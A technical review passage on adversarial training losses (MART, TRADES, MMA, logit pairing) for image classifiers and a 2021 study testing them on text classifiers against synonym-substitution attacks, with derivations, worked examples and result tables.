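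MART is now used mainly as a baseline. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares its method with plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and a fourth method on three datasets. Under AutoAttack, the new method beat the best of the four by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points. Margins of this size are typical of current work on image losses. They are smaller than the 3.4 points that plain adversarial training lost when it ran past its best checkpoint in the WideResNet experiment of Wang, Zou and colleagues.

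None of these comparisons shows which part of TRADES is responsible for its advantage, because TRADES changes both the training attack and the training loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a hybrid to *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 image models, to separate the two. The hybrid finds examples by maximising the KL divergence, as TRADES does, but trains on the adversarial cross-entropy. Sournac and colleagues used their own loss, which, like TRADES, combines a clean term with a consistency term. They kept the loss fixed and changed only what the training attack maximised. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.89% when the attack maximised the cross-entropy and 55.96% when it maximised the KL divergence. When they instead kept the attack and removed the consistency term from the loss, accuracy fell to 0.96%.

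## MMA and logit pairing: enlarging margins and matching scores

TRADES and MART change what a model learns from an adversarial example, but they still use one norm-ball size, fixed in advance, for every image. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training looks for a separate radius for each image. Logit pairing keeps the fixed ball and, like TRADES, penalises differences between a model's outputs for two inputs, but it compares the raw logits. One of its two forms, CLP, uses no adversarial examples. Stronger attacks later lowered the reported robustness of all these methods, by a few points for MMA and to almost zero for CLP.

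### The margin of an input

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, defined the margin of an input as the length of the shortest change that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x+\delta,\, y) \geq 0$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $L$ is the logit margin loss, $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$. This is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. $L$ is negative when the model is right and zero on the boundary where the predicted class changes. For the film review, $L$ is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.7 = -1.25$ before the attacker swaps the words and $\log 0.5 - \log 0.4 = 0.22$ afterwards.

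No attack within radius $\varepsilon$ can fool the model on an input whose margin is larger than $\varepsilon$. MMA therefore tries to enlarge the margins directly:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{misclassified}} -\log p_{y_j}(x_j)$$

The first sum covers the images that the model currently classifies correctly. An image stops contributing once its margin reaches the ceiling $d_{\max}$, so training concentrates on images with smaller margins. The second sum is ordinary cross-entropy on the misclassified images. These images have a margin of zero because they need no change to be misclassified, and a small change to the weights normally leaves the margin at zero. The margin's gradient is therefore normally zero too, so the loss uses cross-entropy to move these images to the correct side of the boundary.

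### Why lowering the loss enlarges the margin

The margin is found by a search, and training on it by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, which supports ordinary adversarial training, does not apply because it requires the set of allowed input changes to stay the same as the weights are updated. In the margin search, the allowed changes are those that fool the model, and that set moves with every update.

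A one-dimensional example shows why the margin can still be improved. Suppose an image can change only along a line, and the logit margin loss is $-2$ at the original image and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. The loss reaches zero at a distance of 4, so the margin is 4. If an update lowers the loss at that point from 0 to $-0.5$ without changing the slope, the loss reaches zero at a distance of 5. The margin has grown by the reduction in the loss divided by the slope.

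The general argument has the same structure. Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest successful change. The loss at $\delta^*$ is zero for any weights, so as the weights change, the direct effect on the loss and the effect of moving $\delta^*$ must cancel:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

At $\delta^*$ the length and the loss also increase in the same direction. If they did not, it would be possible to slide along the boundary to a shorter successful change. The gradient of the length is therefore a positive number $c$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and substituting this into the equation gives

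$$\nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(x,y) = -c\, \frac{\partial L(\delta^*, \theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

In the example with one dimension, $c$ is 2, the inverse of the slope. Gradient descent on the loss at $\delta^*$ is thus gradient ascent on the margin. (The proposition in the paper omits the minus sign, although its proof requires one.)

This derivation assumes that $\delta^*$ is unique and that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives near it. It also requires a matrix built from those second derivatives and the gradient of the loss to have full rank, which guarantees that $\delta^*$ moves smoothly as the weights change. Many image networks violate the smoothness condition because they use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The $\ell_\infty$ norm also violates it wherever several pixels tie for the largest change. For such cases, Ding and colleagues proved a weaker result,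 that the weights can move in some direction that lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and enlarges the margin. This result still requires a unique $\delta^*$. Both results also assume that an input can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of pixels but not of words.

The same analysis shows how adversarial training with a fixed radius can shrink a margin. If the image with a margin of 4 is trained on with a radius of 8, training lowers the loss at a distance of 8. The whole loss curve might shift downwards, which would enlarge the margin, but it might also bend so that it crosses zero at a distance of 3. Ding and colleagues proved that adversarial training with the logit margin loss increases a lower bound on the margin when the radius is smaller than the margin. When the radius is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so the margin can shrink.

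The MMA paper compared MMA with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by measuring the margins of 500 training images in $\ell_2$ (straight-line) distance. After plain adversarial training with a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Plain adversarial training had also pushed some margins well above 2.5, so it was improving images that were already safe without improving many of the difficult ones.

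### How MMA searches for each radius

The logit margin loss is awkward to train on, since its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smooth version that uses all the wrong classes:

$$L_{\text{soft}}(x,y) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y = \log \frac{1 - p_y}{p_y}$$

The soft loss is zero when the true class has a probability of one half. With three or more classes, the model may still classify the input correctly at that point, so the soft boundary lies on the real one or slightly before it. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $1 - p_y$ times the gradient of the soft loss, so both point in the same direction, and MMA can train on ordinary cross-entropy once it has found the boundary.

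For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Classify the clean images and separate the correct predictions from the mistakes.
2. For each correctly classified image, run ten steps of PGD inside a ball whose radius is the margin recorded for that image in the previous epoch.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting change and adjust only its length. If the model is still right, try longer changes, up to 1.05 times $d_{\max}$. If it is wrong, try shorter ones. Ten rounds of bisection, each halving the remaining interval, locate the point where the soft loss crosses zero.
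4. Record that length for the next epoch. If it is below $d_{\max}$, add the altered image to the adversarial batch.
5. Update the weights using the full cross-entropy on the misclassified images, one third of the clean cross-entropy on the others, and two thirds of the cross-entropy on the adversarial batch.

The bisection searches along a single direction, so it can miss a shorter change in another direction and overestimate the distance to the boundary. The theory concerns the exact $\delta^*$, but the algorithm only approximates it.

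Ding and colleagues added the clean cross-entropy on correctly classified images to their original objective because the loss surface around each image was otherwise so flat that PGD had trouble finding $\delta^*$. One network trained without it kept 53.70% accuracy under direct PGD attacks at a radius of 8, but only 46.31% when they also tried adversarial examples made against other networks. The clean term reduced this gap from 7.4 to 3.0 points. Oddly, it also lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%, while raising average accuracy under attack. Their explanation is that a steeper loss surface makes the training attacks stronger.

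Gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation when adversarial examples made for other models succeed where a direct attack has failed. Ding and colleagues thought it unlikely here because they ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, on the first 100 test images, and it fooled the model on none where PGD had failed.

### MMA on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy at several attack radii, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A model counts as correct on an image only if it still classifies it correctly under ten PGD attacks and under every adversarial example generated against the other models in the comparison.

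| Training method | Clean | Radius 8 | Radius 16 | Radius 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, radius 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Plain, radius 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Plain, radius 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| MMA, ceiling 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage here is that it is less sensitive to the choice of maximum perturbation size. Plain adversarial training with a radius of 24 never did better than guessing, while MMA trained normally with a ceiling of 32 and kept most of its clean accuracy. At the usual test radius of 8, MMA was only 0.7 points ahead of plain adversarial training and 5.7 points behind TRADES. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it alongside their own, so the gap with TRADES may not come entirely from the loss.

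Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 41.44% accuracy for the released MMA model at a radius of 8, 5.7 points below the published figure. Plain adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% in the same test, and TRADES had 53.08% at a nearly identical radius. The source of the overestimate is visible in the results for individual attacks. PGD maximising the cross-entropy left MMA with 50.12%, while PGD maximising a ratio of logit differences left it with 41.74%. For the model from Mądry and colleagues, these two attacks gave almost the same result, 44.75% and 44.28%.

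Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a cause in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack that maximises the logit margin raises the logit of a wrong class and lowers that of the true class. Its gradient is the sum of these two parts, and if they have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel moves. When one part dominates across the image, PGD can keep moving in a poor direction even though following the smaller part alone would have led to an input the model misclassifies. Their attack first follows each part separately and then both together. It lowered MMA's accuracy from 47.96% under PGD to 43.82%, and an ensemble that included it reached 41.34%. MMA was one of six models, out of 17, on which the new attack beat the best older single attack by more than two points.

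Ma and colleagues suspect that MMA's own objective makes PGD overestimate the model's robustness. MMA keeps pushing back the nearest boundary until the wrong classes are about equally close, so the model tends to spread its remaining probability evenly over them. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full confidence, has a similar effect. When they applied label smoothing to a network with no adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but their own attack still reduced it to 0%. This is direct evidence about label smoothing, but they did not run an equivalent test on MMA, so their explanation for MMA is an inference.

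MMA is nevertheless a real defence. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of its $\ell_2$ model on CIFAR-10 by only 0.09 points, from 66.18% to 66.09%. On MNIST, MMA kept 91.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 88.50% for the model from Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 networks in the MMA experiments were fairly narrow, which could account for some of their deficit in the $\ell_\infty$ test. But the best-known image benchmark gives little reason to expect MMA to beat plain adversarial training, so when Wang, Yang and colleagues found no benefit from it on text, that did not mean a large advantage had disappeared.

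### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from a gap in what adversarial training teaches. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat, training tells the model that the result is still a cat. It does not tell the model that the altered photograph resembles that particular original more than it resembles any other cat. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this information as a consistency term. For a batch of $m$ examples with adversarial versions $x_i'$, it minimises

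$$J + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x_i') \big\|$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits and $J$ is the usual cost of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, so their $J$ contains the cross-entropy on both.

For the film review, the log-probabilities can serve as logits. They are $(-0.36, -1.61, -2.30)$ for the clean text and $(-0.92, -0.69, -2.30)$ for the attacked one, so the distance between them is

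$$\sqrt{0.56^2 + 0.92^2 + 0^2} = 1.07$$

With a weight of 0.5 on each of the three terms, the ALP loss is

$$0.5 \times 0.357 + 0.5 \times 0.916 + 0.5 \times 1.074 = 1.17$$

(The paper calls its penalty an $L^2$ loss, which can also mean the squared distance. The total would then be 1.21.)

The steadier model from the comparison of TRADES and MART has an ALP loss of 0.69 at these weights, lower than that of the model that the attack fools. With a weight of 0.5, the TRADES loss is instead higher for the steadier model. ALP includes the adversarial cross-entropy, which TRADES lacks, and its distance of 1.07 is also about five times the KL divergence of 0.208 between the same two predictions. The same weight can therefore penalize inconsistency strongly in one loss and weakly in the other.

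Logit distance also constrains the model more than KL divergence does. Adding 1 to every logit of the attacked review would leave the divergence unchanged but raise the distance from 1.07 to 2.21. On MNIST, ALP did consistently better than the KL penalty of virtual adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues suggested that the extra constraint might help training, or that the gradient of the KL divergence might sometimes become too small.

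### The ImageNet result

ALP attracted attention for its results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which no earlier defence had held up against attacks with many steps. Kannan and colleagues trained for about six days on 53 machines. Their version of adversarial training without pairing was 3.9% accurate under attack, and ALP raised this to 27.9%. Accuracy under attack rose less on smaller problems, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

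The ImageNet attacks allowed changes of up to 16 on the pixel scale but took at most ten steps. Each attack also targeted a particular wrong class that it tried to make the model predict. The attacks were targeted because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed merely by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) overturned this result within the year. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they attacked an ImageNet model that the inventors of ALP had released. Increasing PGD from the default 20 steps to 100 substantially lowered the model's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's,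 with a dip close to the image. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticized ALP's training objective. It includes a loss on clean examples, unlike the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. ALP also trained against targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the true class as far as possible.

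Two caveats apply to this refutation. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published numbers came from other, unreleased models. The released model had also been trained with only the clean cross-entropy and the pairing term, which is closer to TRADES than to the ALP formula above. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and also tested the full formula.

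A separate result undermined the comparison that had made ALP look so effective. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet with plain adversarial training and no pairing kept 49.7% accuracy under the ten-step attack, whereas a ResNet-101 trained with ALP had reached 30.2%. Many details differed, since Xie and colleagues used 30 attack steps during training, trained only on adversarial images and ran 128 graphics processors. Their training attacks were also targeted, so targeting alone is unlikely to explain ALP's failure. Most plausibly, the 3.9% baseline came from a poor training run, and most of ALP's 24-point gain made up for that.

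### What remained of ALP

Mosbach and colleagues trained models with and without ALP on three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They then searched for the PGD step size and number of steps that did the most damage and repeated the attack from many random starting points. These are the accuracies under their strongest attack:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
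|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half adversarial examples | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, with ALP | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial examples only | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| The same, with ALP | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the attack radius was 16, twice the usual one. ALP added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half of each batch was clean. When every example was adversarial, it made almost no difference on two datasets and reduced accuracy on the third. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that pairing mainly makes up for the weaker training signal in a mixed batch.

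Pairing without adversarial cross-entropy, the version that Engstrom and colleagues attacked, did surprisingly well on the small datasets, keeping 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet it dropped to 0.8%, and the original ALP model released for that dataset fell from 31.8% under default PGD to 3.6% under a stronger attack. ALP's benefit on images is therefore real in some settings, but far smaller than the ImageNet result had suggested. The image results gave little reason to expect its later success against synonym substitution.

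### Clean logit pairing

CLP began as a control experiment. To find out how much of ALP's benefit came from the pairing term itself, Kannan and colleagues removed the adversarial examples and paired each clean example with another clean example chosen at random:

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2}) \big\|$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and the sum pairs the first half of the batch with the second half. The two members of a pair usually belong to different classes, so the penalty pushes the model to give similar scores to, for example, a 3 and an 8. Training involves no attack and adds negligible computation, whereas adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

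The CLP penalty discourages confidence. It can't teach the model which changes to ignore, since it never involves a changed input. Suppose a model gives one positive review the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and one negative review (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With log-probabilities as logits, the distance between the two reviews' logits is 1.77, and the CLP loss at a weight of 0.5 is $0.357 + 0.5 \times 1.77 = 1.24$. A less confident model that gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) has a distance of 0.72 and a loss of $0.693 + 0.5 \times 0.72 = 1.05$. The second model has the lower loss, but the calculation doesn't show which model an attacker could fool more easily.

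If the penalty uses squared distances, its average over pairs of independently chosen examples is twice the sum of the variances of the individual logits, so CLP penalises how much the logits vary across the dataset. Kannan and colleagues suspected that CLP worked because it made logits smaller, so they tried penalising logit size directly, a method they named logit squeezing. It worked slightly better than CLP on MNIST.

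### Why CLP needed noise

Smaller logits do not by themselves make a model robust. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that moves an image from its true class $y$ to another class $k$, on the assumption that the logits are roughly linear in the pixels:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

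The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. Dividing every logit by ten divides both by ten and leaves the distance unchanged, so a penalty on the logits helps only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gap. In the networks that Shafahi and colleagues examined, adversarial training shrank both, but it shrank the gradients much more.

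With logit squeezing, this happened only when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images. One MNIST model trained with squeezing and no noise had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 64% on clean images. A model with the same squeezing weight, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, had 76% under attack and 97% on clean images. They argue that the penalty alone affects the model only at the training images, and that noise extends its effect to the surrounding points, where adversarial examples lie. Kannan and colleagues also relied on noise for their best CLP results. On MNIST, noise without any penalty raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about 25%.

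All of these accuracies come from PGD-type attacks, so gradient masking could account for some or all of the apparent robustness.

### How far CLP ever worked on images

The original results for CLP looked respectable. On SVHN, it had 39.1% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training, and used a small fraction of the computation. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 86.4%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

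Mosbach and colleagues had to train their own CLP models, because the inventors had released none. They followed the published recipe, including the noise, and strengthened PGD in two stages:

| Dataset | Clean | PGD, default settings | PGD, larger and more steps | The same, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

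The strongest attack on MNIST used 10,000 random starting points for each image. Adversarial training kept 88% accuracy under this attack, a drop of only about seven points. Logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, a collapse like CLP's.

The loss surfaces explain the difference between the columns. Around many images, the CLP models had numerous separate peaks, most of them too low to correspond to a misclassification. PGD climbed the nearest peak and stopped. For some images, harmful inputs existed, but PGD reached them from only a small share of the starting points. This is gradient masking, and SPSA can fail to detect it. Under a single SPSA run, the MNIST model kept 44.8% accuracy, about 40 points more than with the restarts. The SPSA test that had seemed to rule out masking in MMA was therefore weak evidence.

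On CIFAR-10, CLP never appeared robust, even under the default attack, and its clean accuracy was nine points lower than with ordinary training. The one favourable result that Mosbach and colleagues did not retest is the 39.1% on SVHN, which rests on ten-step PGD, the kind of attack that had overstated CLP's robustness on MNIST. CLP's apparent robustness on images was thus mostly an artefact of weak attacks on simple pictures of digits. Since there was hardly any robustness to carry over to text, we don't need the difference between words and pixels to explain its failure there.

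## The 2021 test on synonym substitution

The evidence that TRADES, MMA, MART and CLP fail on text comes almost entirely from one experiment, which Wang and colleagues published at AAAI in 2021. The experiment was secondary to their main goal of making adversarial training on text practical, which required an attack fast enough to run throughout training. After developing one, they combined it with several losses from image research and tested the resulting classifiers against synonym substitution.

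### The training attack

Their attack is the fast gradient projection method (FGPM). PGD moves an embedding along the gradient and usually ends up between words. FGPM uses the gradient only to rank a word's synonyms, so every text it produces consists of real words. If the loss $J$ is roughly linear over short distances, replacing a word with embedding $w_i$ by a synonym with embedding $\hat{w}_i$ changes the loss by about

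$$(\hat{w}_i - w_i)\cdot \nabla_{w_i} J$$

The dot means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. The result is large when the synonym lies a long way from the original word in a direction that raises the loss. For each text, the attack works as follows:

1. List the synonyms of every word in the original text.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding. One backward pass through the network gives all of them.
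3. For each word, find the synonym with the largest dot product.
4. Compare these best synonyms across the whole text, and make the single swap with the largest dot product.
5. Run the model on the new text. If the label is now wrong and fewer than 25% of the words have changed, return the text. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The limit allows ten changed words in an average AG's News item, which has 44 words. The attack can change the same position more than once, but only to synonyms of the original word. Otherwise, a chain of synonyms could lead far from the original meaning.

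Suppose the film review that the model rates 0.7 positive contains the words "moving" and "clever", and that embeddings have two numbers instead of 300. With these invented values, the first round looks like this:

| Word | Gradient | Synonym | Change in embedding | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | (0.8, −0.6) | touching | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 |
| moving | (0.8, −0.6) | stirring | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 |
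| clever | (0.2, 0.5) | smart | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |
| clever | (0.2, 0.5) | ingenious | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 |

The best synonym for "moving" is "stirring", which raises the estimated loss by 0.34, and the best for "clever" is "ingenious", which raises it by 0.22. The attack therefore replaces "moving" with "stirring" and leaves "clever" alone for now. The estimated loss rises from 0.357 to about 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of 0.50 for the positive class. The true value will differ somewhat because the loss is not exactly linear. If the model still labels the review positive, the attack computes new gradients for the altered text and makes another swap.

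FGPM stops at the first text that the model misclassifies, whereas PGD on images uses all its steps to maximize the loss. FGPM's adversarial examples can therefore lie only just across the boundary between two classes. In the six examples that Wang and colleagues print from a question-and-answer dataset, the model's confidence in the wrong class ranges from 43.6% to 57.3%. In one, replacing "jobs" with "work" and "apparel" with "clothe" changed the model's classification of a question about relocating to Manhattan from business to education.

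### What the speed made possible

Greedy search runs the model once for every possible swap. Choosing one replacement in a text of 40 words with four synonyms each takes 160 runs, while FGPM needs one gradient computation. Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on 200 AG's News texts. Against an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word, FGPM took 29 seconds, greedy search 643 seconds and the improved genetic search 47,142 seconds. Adversarial training repeats the attack in every epoch, and at those rates one pass over all 120,000 training texts would take about five hours with FGPM, four and a half days with greedy search and almost eleven months with genetic search.

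The faster attack was not much weaker than the slower ones. It reduced the accuracy of an undefended LSTM to 31.0%, while greedy search reduced it to 35.0%, PWWS to 30.0% and genetic search to 26.5%.

They used FGPM to build a defence called ATFL, short for "adversarial training with FGPM enhanced by logit pairing". With $x'$ for the attacked text and $z$ for the logits, its loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(x') + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert$$

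where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy with the true label. This is the ALP loss from image research, with FGPM supplying the adversarial examples. They set both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5 without tuning them.

ATFL compared well with two defences made for text. The synonym encoding method (SEM) gives all the synonyms of a word the same code before they reach the classifier. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is used in training to compute limits on how far any permitted substitution could move the model's outputs. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics, an undefended LSTM had 12.5% accuracy under PWWS. IBP raised this to 30.0%, SEM to 63.0% and ATFL to 68.5%. Clean accuracy was 74.2% with ATFL and 75.1% without a defence.

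### The comparison of losses

Wang and colleagues tested whether other image losses would work as well by training classifiers on AG's News, whose items belong to four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They used a CNN, which applies filters to short runs of neighbouring words, an LSTM with three layers of 128 units, and a Bi-LSTM with one layer that reads the text in both directions.

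They attacked each trained classifier in five ways: greedy search, PWWS, improved genetic search, FGPM itself, and an adaptation of an early gradient attack by Papernot and colleagues. The original gradient attack picks the word whose difference from the current one best matches the signs of the gradient, regardless of meaning, but they restricted it to synonyms. Because the slower attacks took so long, they tested only 200 randomly chosen texts. "Standard" in the table is adversarial training on an even mixture of clean and adversarial cross-entropy. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the first row for each network covers the full test set.

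| Network and attack | Undefended | Standard | ALP | MART | MMA | CLP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, no attack, all texts | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| CNN, no attack, 200 texts | 87.5 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| CNN, Papernot | 72.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| CNN, greedy | 45.5 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
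| CNN, PWWS | 37.5 | 77.0 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| CNN, genetic | 30.0 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 72.0 | 67.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| CNN, FGPM | 37.5 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| LSTM, no attack, all texts | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| LSTM, no attack, 200 texts | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| LSTM, Papernot | 61.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
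| LSTM, greedy | 35.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| LSTM, PWWS | 30.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 46.5 | 32.0 |
| LSTM, genetic | 26.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 34.0 | 24.0 |
| LSTM, FGPM | 31.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Bi-LSTM, no attack, all texts | 92.5 | 92.8 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Bi-LSTM, no attack, 200 texts | 88.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
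| Bi-LSTM, Papernot | 65.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 65.5 |
| Bi-LSTM, greedy | 40.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| Bi-LSTM, PWWS | 29.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, genetic | 25.5 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 34.5 | 29.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, FGPM | 32.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 |

TRADES gave no protection. Its accuracy, averaged over the fifteen combinations of network and attack, was half a point below that of the undefended classifiers.

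CLP also didn't help the CNN, but it helped the other two networks somewhat, adding 16.5 and 23 points of accuracy under PWWS. Genetic search still reduced the accuracy of those two classifiers to about 34%. The strangest result in the table is for the Bi-LSTM trained with CLP, which had 89.0% accuracy under the Papernot attack but 38.5% under greedy search. The Papernot attack depends on gradients, so the higher figure could be due to gradient masking, which CLP also showed on images.

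MMA and MART provided most of the benefit of standard adversarial training, but they scored lower than it in all fifteen comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points for MMA and 4.0 for MART. Lower accuracy on clean text accounts for one or two of those points.

ALP did best in fourteen of the fifteen cases. Under the PWWS attack, it beat standard adversarial training by 11 points on the CNN, 4 on the LSTM and 1 on the Bi-LSTM, where there was less room to improve.

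Wang and colleagues concluded that the failure of losses like TRADES and MMA indicates an "intrinsic difference" between defending text and defending images. In the slides for their conference talk, they called for more specialised training methods for text. But the winning loss also came from image research, so an image loss can work on text even though the other four failed.

### The formulas they ran

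The names in the table are also slightly misleading because two of the losses differ substantially from the originals. In the comparison below, $x'$ is the text that FGPM found, $u$ is another clean training text chosen at random, and $p$ is the predicted probabilities.

| Loss | As run on text | As published for images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(x) + \lambda\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert$ | $\mathrm{CE}(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\parallel p(x'))$, with $x'$ chosen to maximise the KL term |
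| MMA | $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ if the model gets $x$ wrong, otherwise $\mathrm{CE}(x')$ | The same split, but with $x'$ at the shortest change that fools the model, and only if that change is shorter than $d_{\max}$ |
| MART | $\mathrm{BCE}(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\parallel p(x'))(1-p_y(x))$ | The same |
| CLP | $\mathrm{CE}(x) + \lambda\lVert z(x) - z(u)\rVert$ | The same, with Gaussian noise on the inputs for the best results |
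| ALP | $\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(x') + \lambda\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert$ | The same |

TRADES changed the most. The text version measures the distance between logits instead of the KL divergence, and it uses adversarial examples that FGPM chose based on the true label. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, had named these two features as the differences between ALP and TRADES. The loss that failed on text is thus closer to ALP without the adversarial cross-entropy than to the original TRADES.

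For the film review whose probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the original TRADES loss is 1.61 at its usual weight of 6. The text version at a weight of 0.5 is $0.357 + 0.5 \times 1.074 = 0.89$. The less confident model that the attack does not affect has a loss of 0.69 under both. In this example, the text version still gives the steadier model a lower loss, but by a much smaller margin.

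The version of MMA in the 2021 test omits the method's central idea, Ding and colleagues' search for a separate radius for each image, as well as the ceiling $d_{\max}$. FGPM stops swapping words as soon as the label flips, but it picks swaps greedily and does not look for the smallest number of words that would fool the model. The resulting loss is adversarial training that leaves a text unattacked if the model already gets it wrong. It also omits the clean cross-entropy on texts the model gets right, which the standard loss includes at half weight.

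Neither version of CLP uses adversarial examples in training, so FGPM is used only in the test. The text formula also omits the noise that Kannan and colleagues added to images.

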